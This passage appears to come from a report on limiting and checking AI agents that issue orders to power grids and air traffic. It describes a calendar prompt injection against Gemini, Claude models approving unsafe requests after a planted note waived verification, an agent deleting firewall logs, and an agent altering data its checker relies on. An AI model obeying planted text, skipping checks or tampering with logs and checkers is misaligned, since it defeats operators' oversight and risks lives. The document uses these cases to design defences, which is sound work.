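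Sharma and Pursiainen's four oversight modes come closest to a decision rule, since each has selection criteria. With a human in the loop, the system cannot proceed without approval. With a human on the loop, it runs by itself, but a supervisor can interrupt it. With the human out of the loop, nobody routinely takes part. In the fourth mode, human-in-command, people set the goals, safety limits and escalation thresholds. The selection criteria are verbal, with no numerical thresholds, so two engineers could read "high-consequence" differently and assign the same switching order to different modes.

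| Mode in the authority limits | Sheridan and Verplank | SESAR | Sharma and Pursiainen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advise only | Levels 2 to 4 | Level 1 | No exact match |
| Issue after approval | Level 5 | Level 2 | Human in the loop |
| Issue unless vetoed | Level 6 | Level 3 | Human on the loop |
| Issue and report | Level 7 | Level 3 or 4 | Human on or out of the loop |

Human-in-command has no row of its own because it concerns who writes the limits, and people should do that in every mode. Numbering the levels also makes them look like successive steps. De Rooij repeats other researchers' criticism that the levels are really categories, which a designer can skip or combine, and that the highest level is not a goal in itself.

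### Gradual automation or full authority over simple cases

An organisation can give software more authority by automating one function after another for all its traffic, or by handing over the complete job for a small part of the traffic and enlarging that part later. Eurocontrol's Maastricht centre, which controls the upper airspace over Belgium, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and part of Germany, chose the second approach when it developed ARGOS and decided to hand over simple traffic first. Eurocontrol's *OPS & Automation Strategy* (2019), a set of slides from the centre, calls the first approach "Path A" and the second "Path B".

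The centre objects that gradual automation inevitably passes through a stage in which software makes most decisions and people merely monitor it. *Flight-Based Control Allocation* (de Rooij, Tisza and Borst, 2024), a paper by researchers from Delft and Maastricht, sets out the argument. A controller may need as long to judge whether a proposed solution is safe as to find one herself. As the software improves, she intervenes less often, so she loses practice and no longer has a full picture of the traffic when a hard case arises. If each flight is assigned entirely to her or to the software, she keeps using all her skills on her own flights.

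Whether software should propose clearances or issue them itself depends heavily on how long a controller needs to check each one. Suppose a controller issues 60 clearances an hour and spends 30 seconds on each, for a total of 30 minutes. If software proposes every clearance and she needs 25 seconds to check each one, she saves only 5 minutes. If the software instead handles half the flights entirely, she saves 15 minutes, less the time she spends watching for conflicts between its flights and hers. If each check took 5 seconds, checking every proposal would save 25 minutes, and the case for handing over whole flights would be much weaker.

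#### How ARGOS works

According to the 2019 slides, the project began as an idea for a system to control traffic between one and three in the morning. The software has to send each flight straight to its exit point where possible, let it climb as soon as possible and descend as late as possible, and keep all traffic free of conflicts. Hendrickx defines traffic as conflict-free if aircraft are separated by at least 5 nautical miles now, 6 nautical miles one minute ahead and 8 nautical miles eight minutes ahead.

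The buffer presumably grows because predictions become less accurate the further ahead they look. If two aircraft approach each other at 8 miles a minute each, and both fly 2 per cent faster than predicted, each will be about 1.3 miles ahead of its expected position after eight minutes. Together they will have used up 2.6 miles of the 3-mile margin. The buffers in the 2019 slides were 5, 5.5 and 6.5 miles, and their 1.5-mile margin would not have covered that error. A grid company could write its limits in the same way, for instance by requiring a line to stay below 100 per cent of its rating now, 95 per cent in 15 minutes and 90 per cent in an hour.

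ARGOS sorts flights into basic and non-basic. A basic flight needs little attention, such as one that crosses the airspace at a high, constant altitude. A non-basic flight changes altitude, perhaps several times, or may come close to several other aircraft. Few flights at Maastricht are obviously basic, since about 80 per cent of its traffic climbs or descends. For his thesis, de Rooij showed 15 of the centre's controllers 36 flights on radar pictures and asked what made each one complex. They largely agreed, so one sorting rule could serve all controllers. They most often cited other aircraft that overlapped with the flight in altitude and came within 10 miles of it.

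De Rooij adds that mistakenly giving a simple flight to a controller wastes a little of her time, but mistakenly giving a complex one to the software may be dangerous. Doubtful flights should therefore go to the controller. A basic flight can become non-basic on the way, for example when bad weather forces it onto another route.

#### Evidence from the simulator

In a trial reported by de Rooij and colleagues, six Maastricht controllers each handled the same 104 flights over 95 minutes and could delegate any of them to simple rule-based software. The simulator suggested who should take each flight, but most controllers ignored the suggestions. They still delegated freely, keeping only 23 per cent of total flight time for themselves. In his thesis, de Rooij mentions that one controller missed a conflict because the delegated aircraft was hidden in "a sea of blue aircraft", the colour used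 for the software's flights. In a later experiment, controllers preferred flights that affect one another to be assigned together, either to the controller or to the software.

The software in these experiments never failed, and the simulated pilots always complied. The results are good evidence that controllers would accept shared traffic, but they don't show whether controllers would catch the software's mistakes.

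ARGOS does not strictly follow Path B. At its first level, as de Rooij describes it, the software suggests a plan for every flight and the controller approves or rejects it. The centre intends to introduce this level first so that controllers come to trust the system. At the second level, the software fully controls selected flights. At the third, it handles all flights and alerts the controller when one falls outside the software's "comfort zone". The controller then either monitors that flight or takes over. The centre would therefore start with the duplicated work it criticises, and could still end up giving controllers the monitoring role it wanted to avoid.

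Controllers already use some related tools, including a display that since 2024 has shown them which combinations of altitude and heading are free of conflicts for the next eight minutes. Eurocontrol's *ARGOS Factsheet* describes autonomous control as a future ability for certain conditions, such as night traffic. Researchers were still working on how to sort flights between controllers and automation in January 2026, when Verkade completed a master's thesis on the problem, *Developing a complexity-based flight allocator for a shared human-automation air traffic control environment*, with a Maastricht specialist on the examining committee.

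#### The case for keeping people in every decision

Sharma and Pursiainen give a general reason for keeping people involved, which is that software trained on past data may behave unpredictably when no adequate rule exists, as is common in a crisis. De Rooij also cites a 2016 study of air traffic control in which full automation performed worse overall than an intermediate level of automation involving both human and machine.

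*DLR studies human-AI collaboration for future flight operations*, in Military & Aerospace Electronics, describes a German Aerospace Center project in which a "digital controller" and a human share tasks instead of dividing up the flights. The digital controller performs selected tasks itself and coordinates the division of labour with its human partner. In simulations, these teams handled up to 25 per cent more traffic than the current maximum for a sector. The figure comes from the developer, but it is a reason to doubt that an agent must take over whole flights to save work.

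The cyber agencies advise keeping AI agents to low-risk tasks, which is more cautious than either approach, and the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) adds that organisations should deploy them incrementally. ARGOS starts with simple traffic, which is not necessarily low-risk. An airliner crossing Dutch airspace at two in the morning needs few instructions, so an error is less likely, but a wrong clearance could still kill everyone on board. A grid agent that adjusts one station by 5 megawatts is a much better starting point because an error would do less harm.

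Much of the dispute depends on how long a proper check takes compared with the task itself. The traffic managers who use the FAA's SMART tool review its proposals before congestion develops, so they have time to judge each one. A controller who has seconds to issue a clearance may gain nothing from a proposal she has to verify. Among the five grid instructions, approval is worthwhile for the large generation change and the line repair, because both leave minutes or hours for a check and an error could be serious. Approving every 5-megawatt change would distract a dispatcher from those two.

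### How authority limits fail

Limits that are sensible for each instruction can still allow too much change in total. The agent may change a station by 5 megawatts without approval but needs approval for 40, yet eight 5-megawatt orders in a row have the same effect as one 40-megawatt order. A cap of 15 megawatts an hour only slows this down, since six hours at the cap add up to 90 megawatts. The example entry for Station A therefore limits the total change from the last schedule that a person approved. Once the agent has moved the station 15 megawatts away from that schedule, it needs approval to go further, however long the change took.

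The organisation should cap the combined change in flow on each important line as well as the change at each station, because orders that respect every station's cap can still add up to a large change on a line. Suppose eight stations lie north of a line and eight lie south of it. If the agent lowers each northern station by 5 megawatts and raises each southern one by 5, total generation stays the same and no station exceeds its cap, but the flow across the line changes by up to 40 megawatts. The combined change should include the effects of orders from every other agent and dispatch program.

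Conditions can also move outside the range in which the organisation tested the agent. This is easy to detect when a single measurement exceeds the tested range, such as demand of 1,250 megawatts when testing stopped at 1,100. It is harder to detect when each condition is within its tested range but the combination is rare. In a 200-day test, for example, a certain line might be out of service on 10 days and solar output might be very high on 40. If the two were unrelated, they would coincide on only about 2 days, leaving almost no record of how the agent performs when both occur. The authority limits should list such combinations and require approval for instructions issued under them until the organisation has evidence to relax the rule.

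SESAR's Level 4 relies on the software to detect when it is about to leave its scope, but its assessments are least reliable in unfamiliar conditions. It is safer for a separate program to compare live measurements with the written conditions and withdraw the agent's authority when they are no longer met. The program needs a margin so that authority doesn't switch on and off as demand hovers around 1,100 megawatts. For example, it could withdraw authority at 1,100 and restore it only after demand has stayed below 1,050 for half an hour. Slow changes, such as the growth of rooftop solar, may never cross a threshold, so every entry also needs an expiry date, after which someone must grade it again.

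Emergency exceptions are the third weakness. Suppose the limits let the agent skip approval for the 40-megawatt order whenever a line exceeds 110 per cent of its rating, which happens four times in the first year. Then a new factory connects to the grid, and the line exceeds 110 per cent on three evenings a week, or about 156 times a year. The agent now routinely issues large orders without approval, although nobody has changed the limits.

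An emergency exception to the approval requirement should end after a fixed period, say 30 minutes, unless a named person renews it, and someone should review each use the next day. A third use within a month could suspend the exception until the organisation has reinforced the line or regraded the instruction. The trigger should be a measurement that the agent can neither alter nor interpret. Otherwise a misread rating could falsely indicate an emergency and let the agent act without approval just when its information is wrong.

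## Separating planning, checking, approval and issue

The entry for Station A allows the agent to change the station's output by 5 megawatts at a time. If the agent also holds the password for the link to the station, it can still order a change of 50. Written limits restrain an agent only when another party enforces them, so the organisation has to divide planning, checking, approval and issue among parties that cannot do each other's jobs. Under this arrangement, which security engineers call separation of duties, no single party, human or machine, can both create a consequential instruction and put it into effect.

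### Where separation of duties comes from

The idea is older than computers, but its best-known statement in computing is in Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, which lists separation of privilege as one of eight design principles. A two-key lock is better than a one-key lock because different people can hold the keys, so no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open it. Bank safe-deposit boxes work this way, and so do nuclear weapons that fire only if two people both give the correct command.

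In 1987 David Clark, of MIT, and David Wilson, of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney, applied bookkeepers' separation of duties to computer security. They argued that military systems concentrated on keeping secrets, while a business mostly needs to stop people from falsifying its records. One employee therefore orders the goods, another records their arrival and a third authorises payment, so a clerk who invents a purchase cannot also pay for it. They also wanted the people who certify a program to be different from those who run it. NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* records a workshop that security specialists held in response that October.

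People don't need permanent roles for this separation to work. A clerk may prepare one voucher and pay another, provided that she never pays one she prepared. Similarly, a dispatcher can write one switching ticket and check a colleague's on the same day. The software then has to record who originated each order and compare that name with the approver's.

In many air traffic centres, two controllers share a sector. The planning controller agrees with neighbouring sectors on the levels at which aircraft will enter and leave, and looks for conflicts several minutes ahead, while the executive controller speaks to the pilots. This is a weaker safeguard than a two-key lock, because the executive controller can clear an aircraft without the planning controller's consent, and the planning controller may not notice a mistake in time. A switching order on a power grid is closer to a two-key lock, because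 the substation operator can refuse an order that only its writer has signed.

### The path of a 40-megawatt order

The order to lower a power station's output from 200 to 160 megawatts to relieve an overloaded line shows how the principle applies to an agent. Under the timings given earlier, if the overload begins at 14:00, the agent finishes its proposal by 14:02 and the order must go out by 14:09.

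#### No credentials for the equipment

The agent has no password or key for the station and no network route to it. It can send proposals only to a separate release program, and only that program can contact the station.

The agent reads text from many sources, and an attacker may have written some of it. Kolhe (2026), in *AI Security*, describes an August 2025 demonstration in which researchers planted instructions in a Google Calendar invitation. Google's Gemini assistant read the invitation and could then be made to operate lights, shutters and a boiler. Kolhe argues that permission to read a calendar should never have come with permission to control equipment.

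The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend dividing agents into roles such as "Reader", "Orchestrator" and "Actuator". A Reader could summarise maintenance notes and an Orchestrator could plan from the summary, but neither would be able to send an order. A sentence planted in the notes could still mislead the Orchestrator through the Reader's summary, so the later checks remain necessary.

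Passing a proposal through a separate release program adds a few milliseconds. A more serious drawback is that the agent cannot issue any instructions if that program fails. Dispatchers therefore need another way to reach the station, such as a telephone line, and enough staff to use it.

#### A fixed vocabulary

The release program accepts only commands from a short list, each with required fields. The prototype in *TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026) has four commands: change a generator's output, open a line, disconnect a stated share of the load at a named point, or do nothing. The release program can compose the message to the station from the fields, so the agent never writes the words the recipient hears.

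The list should contain what the agent may do, because a list of forbidden commands covers only the dangers its author thought of. Saltzer and Schroeder explain that mistakes in a list of permitted commands are easier to notice. If an engineer leaves out a harmless command, someone soon complains that it does not work, whereas a dangerous command missing from a list of forbidden ones may go unnoticed until the agent uses it.

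Commands should also state a final value where possible, because a network fault can make the release program send the same command twice. Repeating "be at 160 megawatts" changes nothing, but repeating "lower by 40 megawatts" takes the station down to 120 instead of 160.

An order can have every field filled in correctly and still be unsafe, such as an order to open a heavily loaded line. In Rafy's simulation of a small transmission grid, 421 of 500 proposals made under attack were unsafe, and all 421 passed a check of types and number ranges. The number of unsafe proposals does not measure how often a real agent goes wrong, because they came from a random generator that Rafy had set to choose unsafe actions 84 per cent of the time.

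A fixed vocabulary prevents the agent from ordering a remedy that the designers did not foresee, though the agent can still describe one to a dispatcher as advice.

#### A separate release step

The release program runs the pre-issue check, an automatic test outside the agent, and sends the order only if the order passes and has any required approval. In Rafy's design, if a proposal fails the check, the program sends nothing, lists the limits the order would have broken and refers the matter to a person.

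Rafy proves that such a gate never releases an order that breaks its encoded limits, but the proof assumes that every order passes through the gate and that the equipment obeys only released orders. One forgotten maintenance login at the station makes both assumptions false. (The proof also assumes that the gate's model of the grid is exact, which is a matter for the design of the check itself.)

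The permission check must run again for every order. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn about systems that check permissions once, at start-up, and still rely on that "allow" decision hours later. If the operations manager withdraws the agent's authority at 14:05, an order that passed the check at 14:03 and is still waiting to be issued must fail.

This step is fast. In Rafy's tests, 95 per cent of decisions took less than 0.44 milliseconds, although his grid had only 14 nodes, and a detailed calculation for a national network would take longer. The release program should also be small enough for an engineer to read line by line, because people won't find flaws that let instructions through by mistake during normal use.

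#### An approval that fits one order

When the approver consents, the software creates a token, a digital permit that the release program can verify and the agent cannot forge. Saltzer and Schroeder call this kind of "unforgeable ticket" a capability. The table lists what the token for the 40-megawatt order should contain.

| Field | Entry | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Exact instruction | Be at 160 megawatts, falling by 4 megawatts a minute | The agent changes 160 to 120 after approval |
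| Fingerprint of the evidence, a code that changes if any of the data change | Measurements and line ratings from 14:02 | The approval serves for a situation the approver never saw |
| Originator and approver | The agent and the dispatcher on duty | Someone approves her own order |
| Expiry | 14:09 | The order goes out too late to save the line |
| Serial number | Valid once | The agent reuses the approval in the evening |

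Many commercial tokens are much looser. Kolhe, of the identity-software company Okta, gives an example token that names the human, the agent and the system the agent may contact, and grants the permission "actuator:write". He recommends that such tokens expire after 5 to 60 minutes, but until then this permission covers any write command the system accepts. An agent that sends one order every 10 seconds could send 360 in an hour on a single approval. Xia (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, ties the token to the exact settings and to the evidence the checker used, which is the better model for a binding instruction. In that design the checking program issues the token, and an organisation can also require one from the approver.

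A token expires at the physical deadline or when the evidence goes stale, whichever comes first. A very short expiry can delay orders. If tokens last one minute and one call in ten to the station takes longer, one order in ten has to go back to the approver, who may no longer have time to review it again.

#### No power over the limits, the checker or the logs

Authority limits do not constrain an agent that can edit them. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend forbidding agents to change their own privileges. They also illustrate the danger of broad access with an agent that installs software updates. An insider asks it to apply a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it to.

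Indirect control of the checker is easier to overlook. Suppose the agent can write to the equipment database because it helps keep maintenance records up to date. If it changes a line's rating from 340 to 400 amperes, the checker will approve a current of 360 amperes, although the checker itself is unchanged. The agent and its tools must therefore have no write access to any data the check depends on.

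Each log entry in Rafy's prototype includes a fingerprint of the entry before it, so changing an old decision breaks the chain from that point on. Someone who can rewrite the whole file could recalculate every later fingerprint, but copying the latest fingerprint to a separate machine every few minutes makes such a rewrite detectable.

These restrictions delay changes to the limits, not the orders. If a change needs two engineers and takes a day, the agent works for that day under a limit that staff know is too strict or, worse, too loose. The organisation should let any dispatcher tighten a limit at once and require two people only when loosening it.

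#### Where the time goes

The software steps together add less than a second to the 40-megawatt order, but the person approving it can take up to 7 minutes. A routine 5-megawatt order needs no approval, so separating the steps barely delays it. Delays matter more in air traffic control. Two aircraft approaching each other at 15 miles a minute come 2.5 miles closer during a 10-second approval, which is half the required distance between them.

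### Why telling the agent its limits is not enough

A prompt, the text that tells the agent what to do, can make an output more or less likely, but it cannot block an order. Writing the authority limits into the prompt and leaving out the release program would be cheaper, but the model would receive those limits as text, along with maintenance notes and messages that may contradict them. According to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, in September 2026 OpenAI shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

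Xia compared a voluntary check with an enforced one on a simulated distribution grid with 26 solar installations. Three of Anthropic's Claude models decided whether groups of installations could export more power. Many of the requests would have pushed the voltage above its limit, and in some cases an attacker had falsified the solar data to hide this.

On their own, the models checked independent meters in 89 to 100 per cent of cases, and none of their decisions on 174 unsafe requests with falsified data caused a violation. Xia then told them, in a note supposedly from the company that manages the installations, that verification was not required. The smallest model, Haiku, approved two unsafe requests without reading a meter. Sonnet approved one after reading twelve meters in the wrong places, and Opus approved none. An enforced check outside the agent blocked all three approvals.

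Putting the checking procedure in the prompt had no clear effect when the company's own records were wrong. Across 23 unsafe requests, violations fell from four to one for Haiku but rose from one to four for Sonnet and from none to two for Opus. These counts are too small to rule out chance.

A further experiment complicates the case for enforcement. Xia gave Haiku and Sonnet the checker as an optional tool, then made its token compulsory. When theLLMs could choose, Haiku used the checker in 93 per cent of cases and Sonnet in all of them. Making it compulsory did not reduce violations. Out of 164 unsafe cases each, Haiku went from 10 violations to 12 and Sonnet from 11 to 14, differences that chance could explain. Nearly all the violations came from errors that the checker had missed. The requirement also appeared to reduce the safe power released, by 5 percentage points for Haiku and 2 for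 Sonnet.

Enforcement may add little for a careful agent. But a simple script that never called the checker caused 72 violations when the check was voluntary and none when it was compulsory, although it also released no power. An organisation cannot be sure that its agent will stay careful after the next model update or planted note, so a compulsory check is worth a few points of delayed solar output. The evidence comes from one simulated grid and one family of models.

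### A second AI as the checker

A second language model might read a maintenance note and notice that a crew is still working on a line. A fixed program can calculate the current on that line but cannot interpret the note. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend a secondary agent that validates new tasks against policy before they go ahead. This agent is more useful if it makes different mistakes from the first.

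#### Knight and Leveson's experiment

In N-version programming, proposed in 1978, several teams write the same program separately, and the system uses the output that most versions agree on. With three versions, the system can still produce the correct output if one is faulty and the other two are correct. The expense meant that the method was mostly used in safety-critical systems, but The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people are trying it again now that language models write programs cheaply.

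The method works best if the versions fail independently. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested that assumption in their 1986 paper *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Twenty-seven programmers each wrote a program from the same requirements, and each program went through a million automated tests, as the engineer Jack Ganssle recounts. The individual programs were extremely reliable, but Knight and Leveson found that several programs failed on the same test substantially more often than independence predicts, and they rejected the assumption at the 99 per cent confidence level.

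Supporters of N-version programming criticized the study, and the two researchers responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The study had tested only whether failures were statistically independent, and only for one particular problem. A second version can still be worth having if it shares some failures with the first, but the designer can't multiply the two failure rates to estimate how often both will fail together.

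One explanation is that some cases are hard for every checker. Suppose 99 per cent of unsafe proposals are easy, and each of two checkers misses 0.5 per cent of them. The remaining 1 per cent are hard, and each checker misses half. Each then misses about 1 per cent overall. Even if the checkers share no code or data, a quarter of the hard cases get past both, so together they miss about 0.25 per cent of all unsafe proposals. Multiplying their overall miss rates would give 0.01 per cent.

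#### The common-cause calculation

Engineers call it a common-cause failure when two safeguards fail at once because both depend on the same faulty thing. A simple formula gives its effect. If each checker misses a share *m* of unsafe proposals, and a fraction *b* of those misses has a cause that defeats both checkers, then the share that gets past both is

*b* × *m* + ((1 − *b*) × *m*)²

The first term is the rate of shared misses, and the second is the rate of separate misses that coincide by chance. With *m* at 1 per cent and *b* at one tenth, the first is 0.1 per cent and the second is 0.9 per cent squared, or 0.0081 per cent. The total is about 0.11 per cent, eleven times the figure for independent checkers. The table shows which improvements help.

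| Arrangement | Share that gets through | Per 100,000 unsafe proposals |
|---|---|---|
| One checker that misses 1 per cent | 1 per cent | 1,000 |
| Two such checkers, independent | 0.01 per cent | 10 |
| Two such checkers, a tenth of misses shared | 0.108 per cent | 108 |
| A third checker with the same shared weakness | 0.100 per cent | 100 |
| Two checkers that each miss 0.5 per cent, a tenth shared | 0.052 per cent | 52 |
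| Two checkers that each miss 1 per cent, a hundredth shared | 0.020 per cent | 20 |

The second checker is still valuable at 108, since it stops nearly nine tenths of what the first misses. The third stops only 8 more. Money would do more good spent on making the first two less alike than on adding a third similar model.

An organisation can estimate the shared fraction by testing. If it gives both checkers 3,000 known unsafe proposals, it should expect about 0.3 joint misses if the checkers fail independently and about 3 if they share a tenth of their misses. To show with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 0.01 per cent of unsafe proposals get past both checkers, it would have to test about 30,000 without one joint miss. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence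 at the failure rates demanded of life-critical software.

#### How alike language models are

Language models learn from overlapping collections of text, so they might be expected to make some of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked at random among three wrong answers. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies.

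*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable. Models acting as judges also gave higher scores to models that resembled them. A checker from the same family as the planner may therefore be lenient towards the proposals it ought to question. Neither study used switching orders or clearances, so neither provides a value of *b* for a control room. Together, however, they suggest that one tenth is optimistic for two leading models.

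The best second checker is usually a different kind of program, such as a power-flow calculation, which does not share a language model's tendencies. A second language model is useful mostly for reading, which such a program cannot do. It should come from a different supplier and receive the order and the original documents without the planner's explanation, because a fluent explanation could lead it to accept a wrong order. It should be able to stop an order but never release one. Even with these precautions, a planted sentence in a maintenance note can mislead both models, and using different suppliers does not help if both models read the same false rating.

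More checkers also mean more refusals of safe orders. If each of two checkers wrongly refuses 3 per cent of safe orders and their errors are independent, together they refuse 5.9 per cent. For an agent that proposes 400 safe orders a day, that means about 24 wrongful refusals instead of 12, and somebody has to review each one. A language model may need several seconds to check a proposal, which is acceptable for a switching ticket but rarely for a clearance.

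### Signs that the separation exists only on paper

Control room records are better evidence of whether one party can act alone than organisation charts and software diagrams, which rarely show it. On the night of the Überlingen collision, the centre had two controllers on duty, but one was resting and the other worked both positions. Someone outside the team that runs the agent can check most of the following signs in a day.

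| Sign | How to find it |
|---|---|
| One person in two roles | Search for orders with the same originator and approver. Include cases in which a dispatcher asked the agent for a particular order and then approved it |
| Shared credentials | Look for one account in use at two desks at once, or one key that serves both the agent and the checker. An attacker who steals it gets both roles |
| Approvals faster than reading time | A 120-word proposal takes about 30 seconds to read at 240 words a minute. If most approvals arrive within 10 seconds, nobody is reading |
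| A checker that never refuses | If about 1 per cent of proposals are unsafe, 5,000 proposals should produce about 50 refusals. None at all suggests a check that is switched off or too weak |
| One team or supplier behind both sides | Find out who can update the agent and who can update the checker. If one person can change both overnight, she holds both keys |
| Orders without tokens | Compare the station's own list of orders received with the tokens issued. If the station received 412 orders and the release program used 409 tokens, three orders took another route |

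The last comparison is the most informative because it uses the station's records, which neither the agent nor the release program can alter. Some differences will be due to orders that dispatchers gave by telephone. Any others point to a login or connection that the design does not include, and the organisation should suspend the agent's authority to issue orders until someone has found and closed it.

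## Checking each instruction automatically before it is issued

The release program sends the 40-megawatt order only if it passes the pre-issue check. A typical check predicts what the order would do to the grid and blocks it if the predicted result would violate a limit. Engineers know how to build such checks, but the weak point is the input data. If the check uses the same false line rating as the agent, it will approve the agent's bad order.

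### Simplex and shields

Engineers were putting simple checks around complicated software long before language models existed. Lui Sha named the principle in the title of a 2001 paper, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates it with sorting. Suppose a company has a fast sorting program that is too complex to verify and a slow one that it has proved correct. It runs the fast program, then checks in a single pass that the list is in order. If the list is out of order, or the fast program takes too long, the company runs the slow one instead. Because a list can be in order but missing an item, Sha's design lets the fast program move items but not add, change or delete them. With these safeguards, the result is always correct, even if a person sorting by hand replaces the fast program.

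Commands to machines are harder to check than lists, because often nobody can say whether a command is right. Sha's Simplex architecture therefore tests only whether a simple, well-understood controller could still keep the machine stable after the command, and rejects the command if that controller might not be able to. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated main flight controller and a second one based on the older Boeing 747's. The main controller should keep the aircraft in states from which the second could take over.

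The unverified controller can also be a person. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a student pilot who passed out in a hard turn in an F-16 over Arizona in May 2016. The aircraft dived from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system predicted a crash, levelled the wings and pulled up, without needing any information about why the pilot was diving. Because such a check does not depend on how the controller works, engineers need not verify the check again when the controller changes. This is a great advantage with AI agents, because vendors may replace the underlying model several times a year.

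A check must also cover what can happen after the next moment. Hobbs and colleagues describe a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles an hour. It has not hit anything, so it breaks no limit, but braking cannot prevent a crash. They distinguish allowed states, in which every limit holds now, from the smaller set of safe states, from which the controller can also keep the system within every limit in future.

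*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) applied this to agents that learn by trial and reward. Its "shield" calculates in advance which actions could lead to trouble later. In one example, a 100-litre water tank takes in up to 2 litres a second, and its valve must stay open for at least three seconds once opened. The shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because 6 more litres could arrive before the valve is allowed to close.

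A shield can give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can replace the agent's choice if that choice is unsafe. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026) describes a shield of the second kind, which predicts the load on every line. If any line would exceed its rating, the shield searches a small set of prepared actions for the safe one closest to the agent's choice.

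Replacement is a poor fit for binding instructions because the recipient would get an order the approver never saw instead of the exact one she approved. When an order needs approval, it is better to refuse it and refer the matter to a person. But refusing a dispatch order leaves the line overloaded, whereas the F-16's system had a recovery manoeuvre ready. The control room therefore needs a prepared alternative, such as a list of other stations whose output would relieve the same line.

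### How TwinGridShield checks an order

Rafy's TwinGridShield applies these ideas to agents that use language models. It first checks that the order uses one of four permitted commands and that every field is filled in correctly. Chehade and Zhu (2026), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs to Generate Economical and Reliable Actions for the Power Grid*, show that such checks are not enough. They had a language model choose up to three lines to open after a wildfire shutoff and give its answer in a fixed format. Without fine-tuning, the model's plans failed a full power-flow calculation in half of the scenarios. Fine-tuning reduced the failures to single digits, which is still too many for an operator to issue the plans unchecked.

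#### The network twin and the release rule

TwinGridShield tests each instruction on a network twin, a computer model of the grid that predicts the instruction's effects. The twin uses a simplified method called DC power flow, in which the flow on each line is proportional to the difference between the voltage angles at its two ends. The power entering each node must equal the power leaving it, which gives one linear equation per node. Solving these equations gives the angles, which determine the flows.

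The predicted state must belong to a set of safe states, *S*, which Rafy defines by four conditions:

- The network stays connected, and the equations have a solution.
- No line carries more than its rating.
- Every generator stays between its minimum and maximum output.
- The amount of disconnected load stays within one limit for the whole network and another for critical customers.

With *x* as the present state of the grid, *a* as the proposed order and *f* as the twin's prediction, the release rule is

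*G*(*x*, *a*) = **1**[*a* is well formed] × **1**[*f*(*x*, *a*) is in *S*]

Each bracket equals 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 if it is false. The program releases the order only if *G* is 1. Otherwise it refuses the order and refers the case to a person or to a separately certified controller.

To apply the rule to the 40-megawatt order, suppose the overloaded line is rated at 200 megawatts and carries 210. The twin predicts that half of the 40-megawatt cut will come off this line, lowering its load to 190. Replacement power from another station will raise the load on a second line, rated at 180, from 150 to 170. Both results are within limits, so the program releases the order. If the second line already carried 165 megawatts, it would end at 185, and the program would refuse the order and list the second line as the reason.

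The rule works less well when the grid is already overloaded. A cut of only 10 megawatts would bring the first line from 210 down to 205, but the rule rejects it because 205 is still above 200. A designer should add a separate rule for such cases, for example one that accepts an order if it reduces an existing overload and creates no new one.

#### What the guarantee covers

Rafy's proof that no released order will take the grid out of *S* depends on the three assumptions mentioned earlier. Separation of duties can ensure that every order passes through the check and that the equipment obeys only released orders. But the third assumption, that the twin predicts every quantity in *S* exactly, is never quite true of a real grid.

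In the main experiment, the check released none of the 421 unsafe orders among 500 proposals made under attack. A filter that looked for suspicious wording in the agent's instructions let 210 of them through. But the same digital twin both checked the orders and decided which ones were unsafe, so the result shows only that the program follows its own rule. The check would still have released no orders labeled unsafe if every rating in the twin had been wrong.

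In a second, more informative experiment, Rafy left the checker's data unchanged but judged the orders against a grid with different loads or lower line ratings. The table gives the unsafe-approval rate, which is the share of truly unsafe proposals that the checker approves.

| Difference between the twin and the real grid | 5 per cent | 10 per cent | 20 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each load differs at random by up to this much | 1.94 | 4.02 | 5.63 |
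| Every line rating is lower by this much | 10.24 | 16.85 | 30.09 |

Random load errors do less harm than rating errors that all run in the same direction, because load errors at different nodes partly offset each other. The overheated line in the section on liability had a rating error of this kind, as its true rating was 15 per cent below the 400 amperes in the database.

A safety margin would have caught that error. If the check allowed only 80 per cent of the listed rating, its limit would be 320 amperes, and it would reject an order that leads to 360. It would also reject many orders on lines whose ratings are correct. Rafy recommends such margins without measuring their drawbacks.

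The experiment has other limitations. Rafy invented the line ratings. DC power flow does not calculate voltages, so the check cannot detect an order that pushes them too high. The check also evaluates one order at a time and looks only one step ahead, so an order could pass and leave the grid within every limit but with no good order to issue next.

#### Looking further ahead in air traffic

An air traffic clearance takes minutes to carry out, so checking it requires predicting a whole flight path. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (Kent, De Ath et al., 2026) describes an agent, Mallard, that would do this for each manoeuvre before issuing it. Mallard keeps aircraft on fixed routes with parallel lanes 3.5 nautical miles to either side, so it can choose among a few lanes and levels instead of any heading. It then simulates up to an hour of traffic under different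 winds and with slow pilot responses. It also simulates 15 minutes without further instructions, to test whether the aircraft would stay separated if the radio failed.

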